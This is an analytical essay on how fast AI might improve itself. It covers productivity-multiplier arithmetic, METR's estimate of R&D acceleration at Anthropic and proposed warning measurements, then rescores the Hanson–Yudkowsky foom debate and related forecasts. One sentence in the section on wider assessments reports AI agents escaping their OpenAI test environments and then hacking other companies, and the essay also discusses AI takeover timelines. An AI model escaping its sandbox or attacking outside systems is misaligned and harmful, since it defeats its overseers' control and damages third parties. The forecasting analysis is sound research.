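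OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. The true figure would be lower if a team that lost 40% of its people lost less than 40% of its output, for example because the remaining members duplicated less work. The trade was also hypothetical.

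In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger gain, with a median of four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI help worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely.

### How the remaining work limits the total

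If a share f of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 46% of the work makes the job 1.85 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast.

The formula assumes that f is a share of working time, that the remaining work doesn't change, and that nobody has to wait for the agents or check what they did. If the agents' part takes a tenth of its former time instead of none, the gains are much smaller:

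| Share done by agents | Speed-up if instant | Speed-up if ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 10 |

The right-hand column also applies if the agents work instantly but a person spends six minutes checking each hour's worth of their work. Automating the last few per cent of the work then causes no explosive speed-up unless agents can do the checking too.

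In software development outside the AI companies, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan reported on in September 2026. Those numbers fit the formula if coding used to take about 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. If the typical gain in coding was below 180%, coding must have taken a larger share of the time. Downloads did not rise in line with releases, so some of the extra releases may have had little value.

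The fixed recipe behind the formula doesn't always hold. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs a set amount of code, instant coding can at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. But Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in an analysis on which others at METR disagree, used a model in which extra code can partly replace other work:

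researcher output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. AI may also write longer code for the same job. If its code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure from METR's first trial, a more detailed version of the model gives a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's own central estimate was about 2.5 times.

Overall AI progress speeds up less than the researchers do, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa calculated that a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would make research and development about 1.8 times as fast, using weights that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had suggested. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives lower figures, with engineering 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.15 times as fast.

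### From 46% to the last few per cent

An error of one percentage point in f matters little at 46%, where it changes the speed-up from 1.85 to 1.89 times, but going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed-up from 50 to 100 times. No current measurement of research is accurate to one percentage point.

Extrapolation has the same weakness. Suppose f itself had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, like OpenAI's success rate for shorter tasks. A straight line and an S-shaped (logistic) curve both fit those two points exactly, but they lead to different takeoffs:

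| Path after October 2026 | 90%, or 10 times as fast | 99%, or 100 times as fast | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13 months | 16 months | Under 3 months |
| S-shaped curve | 16 months | 32 months | 16 months |

The two paths stay so close for the first year that changes in what researchers delegate to AI could hide the difference. A single new ability could remove the last obstacles at once, although an S-shaped curve may seem more natural for a percentage.

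The leftover tasks are also likely to differ in kind, since people delegate what agents do well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had reached the employee standard on any task, although Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

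A model can have a high average score without completing any task, because completing a task often means meeting many requirements at once. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements. A model that meets each one 65% of the time meets all ten only about 1% of the time. That success rate rises to 14% if the model meets each requirement 82% of the time, 60% at 95%, and about 90% at 99%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how steady improvement on individual requirements could quickly increase the amount of work agents can do unaided.

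Some evidence suggests that AI is starting to do this harder part of research. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers sampled some of the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model and credited those to people, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' judgement.

### Whether AI is improving faster

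The most direct test of the feedback is to check whether AI capabilities are rising faster now that AI does part of the research. A small team from METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's estimate from code.

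METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it is far from conclusive. With models from all developers included, the acceleration falls to 1.4 times. The tasks behind the scores have clear right answers, unlike much research. Nobody could observe Anthropic working without AI, so the 80% figure is a judgement. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

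AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing AI research. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer and which improved two to three times as fast as other models. People developed reasoning models mainly in 2024, when AI did little of the research.

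If AI help really doubles the pace of progress but then adds nothing further, every two years' worth of progress at the old pace will take one year. A hard takeoff requires more than this one-time doubling, because the pace has to keep rising quickly.

Epoch's public index shows no sudden jump. Its top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader. That gap equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, while AI Impacts, in its study of past inventions, counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. Small differences in the index are also unreliable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had given GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below its November score, and that difference equals more than two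 months of progress.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. An outsider who thinks a model took 10^27 operations when it took 10^26 attributes a tenfold gain to computing power when it came from better methods. If such errors have grown over time, outsiders have underestimated software progress, and possibly the returns to research.

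That makes a takeoff driven by software alone somewhat more plausible. It also means people who watch only for larger training runs could miss the start of such a takeoff. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a lack of computing power for experiments could still slow automated researchers down.

### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Forecasters still disagree despite these results. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel also published, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of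 an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts have different end points. If full automation includes physical work, it could come years after AI surpasses experts. Erdil's numbers also allow a substantial chance of an early takeoff. If an explosion would soon bring full automation, they imply about a 10% chance of an explosion each year until 2029, and about 4% each year from then until 2040.

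Patel and Erdil both know that AI went in a few years from failing at school math problems to proving famous conjectures. This progress was a major reason Patel changed his mind, and the title of the essay presents it as a preview of what will happen to AI research. Erdil (2025) argued in an earlier essay, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, that trends are a good guide only for tasks that AI can already do passably. For other tasks, he argued, forecasters should consider how hard the tasks themselves are, including how much data exists and how expensive it is to tell a system whether it has succeeded.

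Mathematics is a doubtful model for AI research because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computation, whereas a decision about which research direction to pursue may take months and a lot of computing power to test. The share of tasks that agents finish should keep climbing if the remaining tasks are harder versions of the ones they have mastered, but it could stall well short of 100% if those tasks depend on judgement that agents have hardly begun to acquire.

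But Erdil also used the same reasoning against sceptics. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions, all of which seemed important by 2025. Erdil also expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than perception and movement. Someone who accepts all this should expect surprises in both directions, which fits a forecast with a late median but a substantial chance of an early explosion.

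### Measurements that would give warning

Unlike most of Vinge's warning signs, four measurements could help to tell a hard takeoff from a soft one early, though the warning times below are rough estimates:

| Measurement | Sign of a hard takeoff | Sign of a soft takeoff | Warning of a hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' research on a fixed set of chips | Each equal gain takes less time than the last | Each takes longer | Possibly a year or more |
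| Human help needed in whole research projects | Disappears from every type of work within months | Persists in some types for years | Months |
| Time to build each new model | Falls from months towards days | Levels off at weeks or months | Weeks |
| Pace of a capability index | Rises with every release | Stays steady or rises slowly | Little or none |

The fixed-chip test could come first because a company doesn't need a fully automated laboratory to run it. It could let agents repeatedly improve the training of a small model, without new chips or human ideas, and time each 10% gain in efficiency. If each gain takes less time than the last, better software is speeding up the work more than its growing difficulty is slowing it down. The main weakness is that methods which help a small model may not help a large one.

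Whole projects are a better test than separate tasks because they include choosing the question and deciding what the results mean. In the earlier example, the time people would have between research going ten times as fast and a hundred times as fast is under three months on the straight line and 16 months on the S-shaped curve.

Falling build times would be a later warning sign. If a new model takes three months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the first drop becomes clear after four and a half months, when the second model is finished. About five weeks later, developers would be building models in under a week. If build times stop falling at two months, a takeoff within weeks would require an AI that can greatly improve itself without anyone training a new model.

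A change of pace takes even longer to show up in a capability index. If the pace doubles from 14 points a year to 28, the extra gain takes about two and a half months to reach three points, the difference between the two scores for GPT-6 Astra. That delay is short enough for tracking a soft takeoff over several years, but a hard takeoff could be over within it.

Faster growth in AI companies' combined revenue can be a misleading sign of an AI acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth sped up.

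Outsiders would also learn of most of these signs late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, called it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The review appeared nearly four months after that date, which is longer than a hard takeoff would last. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. This could shorten the delay, but even monthly figures might come too late if the takeoff lasted only weeks.

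## How later observers judged the debates

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, before capable AI existed. By 2026, observers could compare much of what the two men had said with working systems. Several had tried to judge who won, but they reached different verdicts, mostly because they based them on different statements.

### What there is to score

The central claim is still open because no AI has gone from unimportant to all-powerful within weeks, and none has surpassed people at everything by a slower route. Even the final outcome may not clearly show whose forecast was better. If Hanson gave foom a 1% chance and Yudkowsky 10%, roughly the odds Hanson stated in 2008, a foom would favour Yudkowsky by ten to one, while a takeoff without one would favour Hanson by only 1.1 to 1.

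Judges have therefore turned to side predictions, such as whether AI would need a lot of computing power. Hardly any of these predictions came with a date or a probability, so each judge has to decide what would have counted as success. The predictions are also only loosely connected to foom. For example, AI companies might copy each other's methods for decades, as Hanson expected, until one of them builds an AI that leaves the others behind.

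### Seven predictions, rechecked

The most detailed scoring is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review. The reviewer used only the collected debate, which runs to roughly 700 pages, to avoid picking quotations that suited one side, and considered only predictions on which strong evidence had since arrived. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whether events would have surprised a believer in Hanson's view more than a believer in Yudkowsky's, or the reverse.

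The review predates AI agents that can work for hours on their own, so some of its verdicts need to be reassessed. Yudkowsky agreed with each prediction in the table, and Hanson did not.

| Prediction | Better forecaster, 2023 review | Better forecaster, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, is a dead end | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, slightly | Yudkowsky, more clearly |
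| AIs can't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Split |
| Improvements to one AI won't help others much | Hanson | Hanson, while people make the improvements |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Hanson, by less |
| The right design matters more than human knowledge | Unclear | Unclear |
| A few big insights will be enough | Unclear, leaning to Hanson | Split |

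The dispute over Cyc is the easiest to judge. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, but no leading AI system of 2026 depends on it. He had also repeated Lenat's argument that people must enter facts by hand until a program knows enough to read for itself, and language models skipped that stage by learning from raw text. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English word in an AI system with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would turn out to know almost nothing about the real world.

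The review counted emulations as a small win for Yudkowsky, because Hanson had thought they were only marginally more likely to come first and both men gave very wide ranges of dates. That win has since grown. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, but that brain has about 140,000 neurons while a human brain has about 86 billion, and a map alone doesn't make a working copy. However, Yudkowsky and Hanson both called the alternative "hand-coded" AI, and today's systems learn most of what they do from data.

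### Whether AIs can share what they know

The review's most disputed verdict is about whether AIs can easily share what they have learned. Yudkowsky had doubted that AIs could read each other's concepts, and expected this to get harder as AIs became more sophisticated. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for cars and computers, and sharing to become easier. The reviewer called Hanson the clear winner. Most leading systems now use one design, the transformer, and engineers routinely connect a language model to one that processes images. They can also merge some networks by averaging the numbers inside them.

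Several commenters thought this point should have gone to Yudkowsky. One pointed out that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one. Another doubted that anyone could easily combine a model trained on fact X with one trained on fact Y to get a model that could recall both. A third replied that averaging the weights of language models does work, but that the models usually need to share the early part of their training, which rules out most pairs from different companies.

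Others pointed to a cruder method that hobbyists were already using, which was to train smaller models on examples written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By 2026 this technique, called distillation, was common in the industry. Human language served as the common language that Yudkowsky had said two AIs would need. He was largely right that the internal concepts of separately trained models don't fit together, but Hanson was right that much of what one project's AI learns can leak to its rivals, which is what matters for a local takeoff.

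The reviewer thought Hanson was entirely right about the sharing of improvements in method. A better transformer helps with speech, text and images, whoever invented it. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had meant the changes a self-improving AI makes to its own code, which it might not be able to sell to an AI built differently. That version remains largely untested, because people have so far made or approved most of the improvements. But the evidence on ordinary improvements favors Hanson, since even Fable 5.2's record score in November 2026 put it only about four months of progress ahead of the previous leader.

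### Computing power and insights

Yudkowsky was probably most wrong about computing power. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson said that AI tends to succeed when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The 2023 review describes the following years in almost the same terms. AlexNet, the image recognition network of 2012, owed much of its success to graphics chips, which let its makers train a far larger network. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase overall.

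Commenters argued about what would have happened if someone had sent either modern chips or the paper that introduced the transformer back to 2008. Researchers with the chips might have invented the transformer sooner, while researchers with the paper might have made a lot of progress on the hardware they had and then bought more. The thought experiment shows that hardware and algorithms each made the other more valuable, so the question of which mattered more may have no single answer.

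Kaplan's statement that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view. But 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed for training, would take a 2008 desktop about 30 million years at 100 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky's guess was about running a mind, and running a trained model takes far less computation than training it. However, he also expected his AI to learn and improve itself on modest hardware, and nobody has come close to building such a system.

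He has since said that AI research relies on huge amounts of computing power because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". If so, his claim about what is possible could be true even though he was wrong about how AI would develop. But nobody could test that claim without a much better researcher, so it is a poor defence of a forecast.

The last item on the list is the argument over whether AI needs a few big insights or thousands of small ones. The reviewer leaned towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's Sam Altman had attributed GPT-4's advance over GPT-3 to many small changes. A commenter answered that the idea behind the transformer is very simple and that GPT-4 was mostly a bigger version of earlier models.

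Reasoning models have since provided a better test. Training a language model to reason at length by rewarding correct answers is close to a single insight, and it noticeably sped up progress. OpenAI announced its first such model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published one with similar results in January 2025. An insight of the size Yudkowsky had in mind gave OpenAI a lead of about four months, because others copied it as quickly as Hanson would have expected.

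### A slight edge

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done "a little better" than Yudkowsky, and would have accepted any verdict from a tie to a large win for Hanson. Hanson won three of the five clear items, but small changes in scoring would erase that lead. If the commenters are right about exchanging learned content, Yudkowsky leads three to two. If the items on exchanging learned content and sharing improvements count as one prediction, because both depend on whether designs converge, they tie at two each.

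Some commenters also thought the list was too kind to Hanson. One argued that Hanson was enthusiastic about Cyc because he believed intelligence needs a great deal of custom engineering for each skill, and that anyone who believed this would have been astonished that a single kind of network could learn so many skills. Another reader thought after reading the original debate that Yudkowsky's arguments could be repaired, despite his dismissal of large neural networks, but saw no good way to defend Hanson's.

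The review also drew a lesson about method. Hanson had used economic ideas with a long record, and correctly predicted that designs would converge and that competitors would benefit from each other's work. Yudkowsky had used his own account of human evolution, which misled him about computing power. The lesson is fair but leaves out the failures of Hanson's approach. In 2017, for example, he estimated that AI might need centuries to match people across the whole economy if past rates of progress continued. That looks very unlikely in 2026, when AI does a growing share of AI research.

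### AlphaGo Zero as evidence

Yudkowsky has given a very different verdict. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that AI researchers had long wanted to do without human knowledge, which can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable. The program learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It used one neural network where its predecessor had used two, and after three days it was better than any person.

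Days later, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that this favoured his side in three ways. Centuries of human knowledge about Go had proved unnecessary. A single laboratory had pulled ahead without buying components from an industry of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, without the kind of self-improvement he had predicted. He admitted that "reality held a more extreme position than I did", and that he would therefore have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

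Yudkowsky can claim credit for an event he would have bet against if his view gave it a higher chance than Hanson's did. If Yudkowsky's view gave such rapid progress a 10% chance and Hanson's gave it 2%, the event favours Yudkowsky's view by five to one, although both men would have been surprised. The claim therefore depends on whether Hanson's view gave the event a much lower chance.

Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple tools that are superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had claimed that a system able to do most jobs in an economy would need a complicated combination of many tools, and he had not ruled out new ones. In 2016, after an earlier Go program's success, he had argued that one invention can transform a company's product but can't change a country's growth much, because that growth depends on so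 many products. He thought human-level AI would be more like the country. He suggested that anyone who believed AI software was different could collect data on many software projects and show that improvements in AI came in unusually large and general steps.

Yudkowsky's second point has held up worst. DeepMind did have a lead, but it was short. In May 2018, less than seven months after the announcement, Facebook released a program that used the same method and had won all 14 of its games against leading professionals.

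In the 2023 review's view, later systems instead suggested that human knowledge matters. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II started by imitating human players, and GPT-4 learned from a large share of all human writing. The review mistakenly said that OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 also started by imitating human players. That program learned by playing against itself, although people designed its rewards and scripted some of its choices. The review also counted the contributors to PaLM 2, a Google language model, and found 18 credited for work on data, more than for the model's design.

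As of 2026, the leading models combine the two approaches. Developers train them first on human text and then on problems whose answers a computer can check, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero was trained on Go. The second stage has made them better at parts of mathematics than the people whose writing they learned from, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But his side would be completely right only if someone built a comparably general system without using human text, and nobody has.

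### Language models and foom

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs, even at tasks nobody had trained it for. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2021. He recalled that Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for every field, and said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he himself had argued for.

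Language models are much better evidence than a Go program because they are general, but the evidence is mixed. It is surprising on Hanson's view that a simple design can write essays, translate and program, and on Yudkowsky's that it needed enormous amounts of computing power and human text. Yudkowsky has admitted he was surprised by how far such systems could get with larger computers. He also thought that if AI can reach or pass human level just by growing, without rewriting itself, it is more plausible that people would spend some time with impressive AI below superintelligence before any foom began. This weakens his original forecast.

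In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander judged that events had made the old debate partly obsolete. Machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation, so Hanson's detailed picture of an economy of emulated people had become less relevant, and Paul Christiano had replaced him as the main defender of gradual change. Alexander's verdict on the contest between Christiano and Yudkowsky was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction about output doublings a 69% chance, down about four points after his debate with Yudkowsky. In a small reader survey, where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 with Yudkowsky, the median moved from 5 to 7. Both results measure how persuasive the two men were, not which of them was right.

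The AI researcher Steven Byrnes rejected most of this evidence in a 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom*. He argued that the foom claim was about a different kind of AI from language models, which he said will not become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from AI that learns and plans more like a human brain. He thinks this kind would need far less computing power than language models, and that it would take only a little more research to get from the first version that seemed interesting to superintelligence.

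If Byrnes is right, language models provide little evidence about foom, so neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson can support his view by citing GPT-3's abilities or the many chips it needed. The argument is coherent, and it would explain why a sudden takeoff hasn't happened yet. But it has become harder to defend since 2025, because language models have proved major conjectures and done long research tasks. It also postpones the test, since its defenders can dismiss any slow progress by existing AI as progress by the wrong kind of AI. A fair version of the argument would name something that language models will still be unable to do by a given year.

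### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did make one forecast with numbers and a deadline. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano recorded their forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a gold medal an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

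In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. According to a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the two had at different times talked about an AI that existed by the end of 2025 and one built before that year's contest. The difference could have caused a dispute, but the July results satisfied both versions.

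The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, a move from 50% to 67%. Christiano called this one bit of credit for Yudkowsky, and said he himself would have earned only an eighth of a bit if no AI had won gold.

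That ratio compares two forecasters, but the evidence on takeoff speed depends on how likely gold was if a hard takeoff was coming, compared with a soft one. Christiano had said he might move from a 30% chance of a hard takeoff to 50% if an AI won gold. Together with his 8% forecast for gold, this implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and a little under 6% otherwise. A failure to win gold would therefore have lowered his chance of a hard takeoff only from 30% to 28%.

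His reason was that sudden success would suggest that progress depends more on the engineering effort put into a problem and less on the slow, smooth growth of models. But he had also said he would move less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problem. That is what happened. In 2025, both companies' models failed on problem 6, the hardest under his rule. The year before, a DeepMind system had solved a problem 6 that only five contestants could do, but this didn't count as the hardest problem because his rule chose by subject and picked problem 3 that year, which the system didn't solve.

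There are good reasons to change one's estimate even less. Christiano described the forecast as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he and Yudkowsky had each spent only a few hours on it. A commenter thought a likelihood ratio of 1.05 more reasonable than 2, and Christiano agreed that readers could sensibly ignore the result. A ratio of 1.05 would raise a 30% chance of a hard takeoff to 31%, while a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 39%.

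Yudkowsky's number was not unusual either. One commenter guessed that most people in deep learning would have gone above 16%. Another gave 30%, apparently from a general feeling that the task was easier than it looked. That person gave the actual outcome nearly twice the probability Yudkowsky did, without any theory of foom. The result therefore supports people who expected rapid progress in mathematics, whatever they thought would happen after AI reached human level.

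Christiano had also warned that the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people work, because few people had been working on AI for mathematics. By 2025, however, the best-funded AI companies were competing for the medal. DeepMind's system had reached the silver standard in 2024, although it took up to three days on some problems. Going from silver to gold in a year is steep progress, but it is also what Christiano expects when many people work on the same problem.

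Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a forecast on which Yudkowsky would be the confident one, but they couldn't find a clear disagreement that would be settled before a takeoff. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as a company spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano didn't expect that either until after people had faced the main dangers.

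### Wider assessments of the early arguments

Other critics have judged the arguments themselves instead of the side predictions. Ben Garfinkel, who also examined the evidence from economic history, said in a 2020 interview that the classic case for danger from AI relied heavily on a sudden jump in ability, and that its proponents had done surprisingly little to show that one was likely. Without the jump, people would meet milder versions of the same problems first and could learn from them. Events in 2026 partly fit this pattern. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), looking back at the year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared, describe AI agents that escaped from their test environments at OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents gave people a warning well before any takeover, but it will help only if they act on it.

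The philosopher David Thorstad made the broadest attack in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which is an extraordinary claim. He gave several reasons to doubt it: good ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, physical resources run out, and large gains in computing power have tended to produce much smaller gains in what computers can do. He examined the best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, and concluded that neither came close to overcoming these doubts.

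Thorstad was right that Good and his successors mostly assumed the returns needed for an explosion. His objections are reasons to doubt an explosion, but they don't rule one out. For example, estimates of r (the returns to research) lie on both sides of the threshold for an explosion. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 also gives believers some of the evidence Thorstad said they lacked, although nobody knows how long the acceleration will last.

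Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the history of AI forecasting for Open Philanthropy in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016). He found that early excitement about AI was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later accounts exaggerated it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect soon, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow jobs. A few famous failures are therefore weak grounds for dismissing all later forecasts, as people often do. They are even weaker evidence about takeoff, because the early optimists were wrong about when AI would arrive and seldom said how fast it would advance afterwards.

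### Where the participants ended up

Hanson's view has hardly changed. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later statement in which he expects a roughly decade-long transition some time in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. That is a little slower than the doubling time of a week to a month in his 2008 article.

Christiano has moved much further. When he recorded the olympiad forecasts, he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. In November 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

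This is mainly a change in Christiano's timelines, but it also affects his best-known forecast. If world output has grown by 3% a year for three years, it would have to grow by 83% in the fourth to complete a four-year doubling. A takeover on the schedule he now considers possible would almost certainly come before that doubling was complete, as Yudkowsky predicted. Output might still complete the doubling afterwards, so the takeoff could still count as slow by Christiano's test. His broader claim, that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it, has held up well so far, since AI agents have been doing some AI research for at least a year.

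Younger forecasters now lead the debate, and they give numerical probabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at 20%. If one happens before then, the result will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1, and if not, it will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1. Kokotajlo also predicted superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil predicted that by then AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store for video games, and robots would fold laundry at about human speed.

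### Lessons that don't depend on the winner

Dated forecasts are far more useful than arguments about who was right in spirit, because later readers can check them against events. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before ChatGPT. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) compared the essay with what had happened, and the interviewer found it "frighteningly accurate". To check the 2008 debate in the same way, a reader would first have to decide what the participants had meant. A commenter on the 2023 review distinguished forecasters, who predict what will happen, from astrologers, who write things that readers will later interpret as correct predictions.

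Relying on participants' memories makes the debates harder to judge. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that humans can design cars even though the brain has no special region for it, which suggested that simple designs would be very general. The reviewer searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else, but a judge can't give him credit for it based on his recollection alone. The reviewer advised ignoring anyone who boasts of a great record without pointing to specific predictions.

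Judges also need to apply one standard to everybody. In 2022 Garfinkel published a list of Yudkowsky's early predictions that had failed, such as his expectation in the 1990s that nanotechnology would arrive by about 2010. Some readers welcomed the list as proof of a bad record. One of them had argued shortly before that Yudkowsky's successes didn't count because he had never given probabilities. By that standard, failed predictions made without probabilities shouldn't count either.

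A forecast about AI usually contains several claims, and getting one right doesn't show that the others are right. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about speed and scale. Yudkowsky was right in 2008, when few people took the idea seriously, that AI would become one of the most important technologies in the world. But Hanson thought so too, so this doesn't help decide between them, and it isn't evidence that a takeoff will last weeks.

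Verdicts also depend on when they are made. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, says that short timelines became fashionable in late 2024, went out of fashion in the second half of 2025, and returned in early 2026, while AI kept getting more useful throughout. A judge writing in each of those periods might have named a different winner. The 2023 review appeared when computing power seemed to explain almost everything, which favoured Hanson.

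Forecasters should agree on a measurement before they argue. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery terms, and thinks many people who now seem relaxed about AI expect human-level systems soon but expect them to change the physical world slowly. She proposes asking instead how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI had taken over all their intellectual work. If one forecaster answers two and another answers fifty, engineers could later check which was closer.
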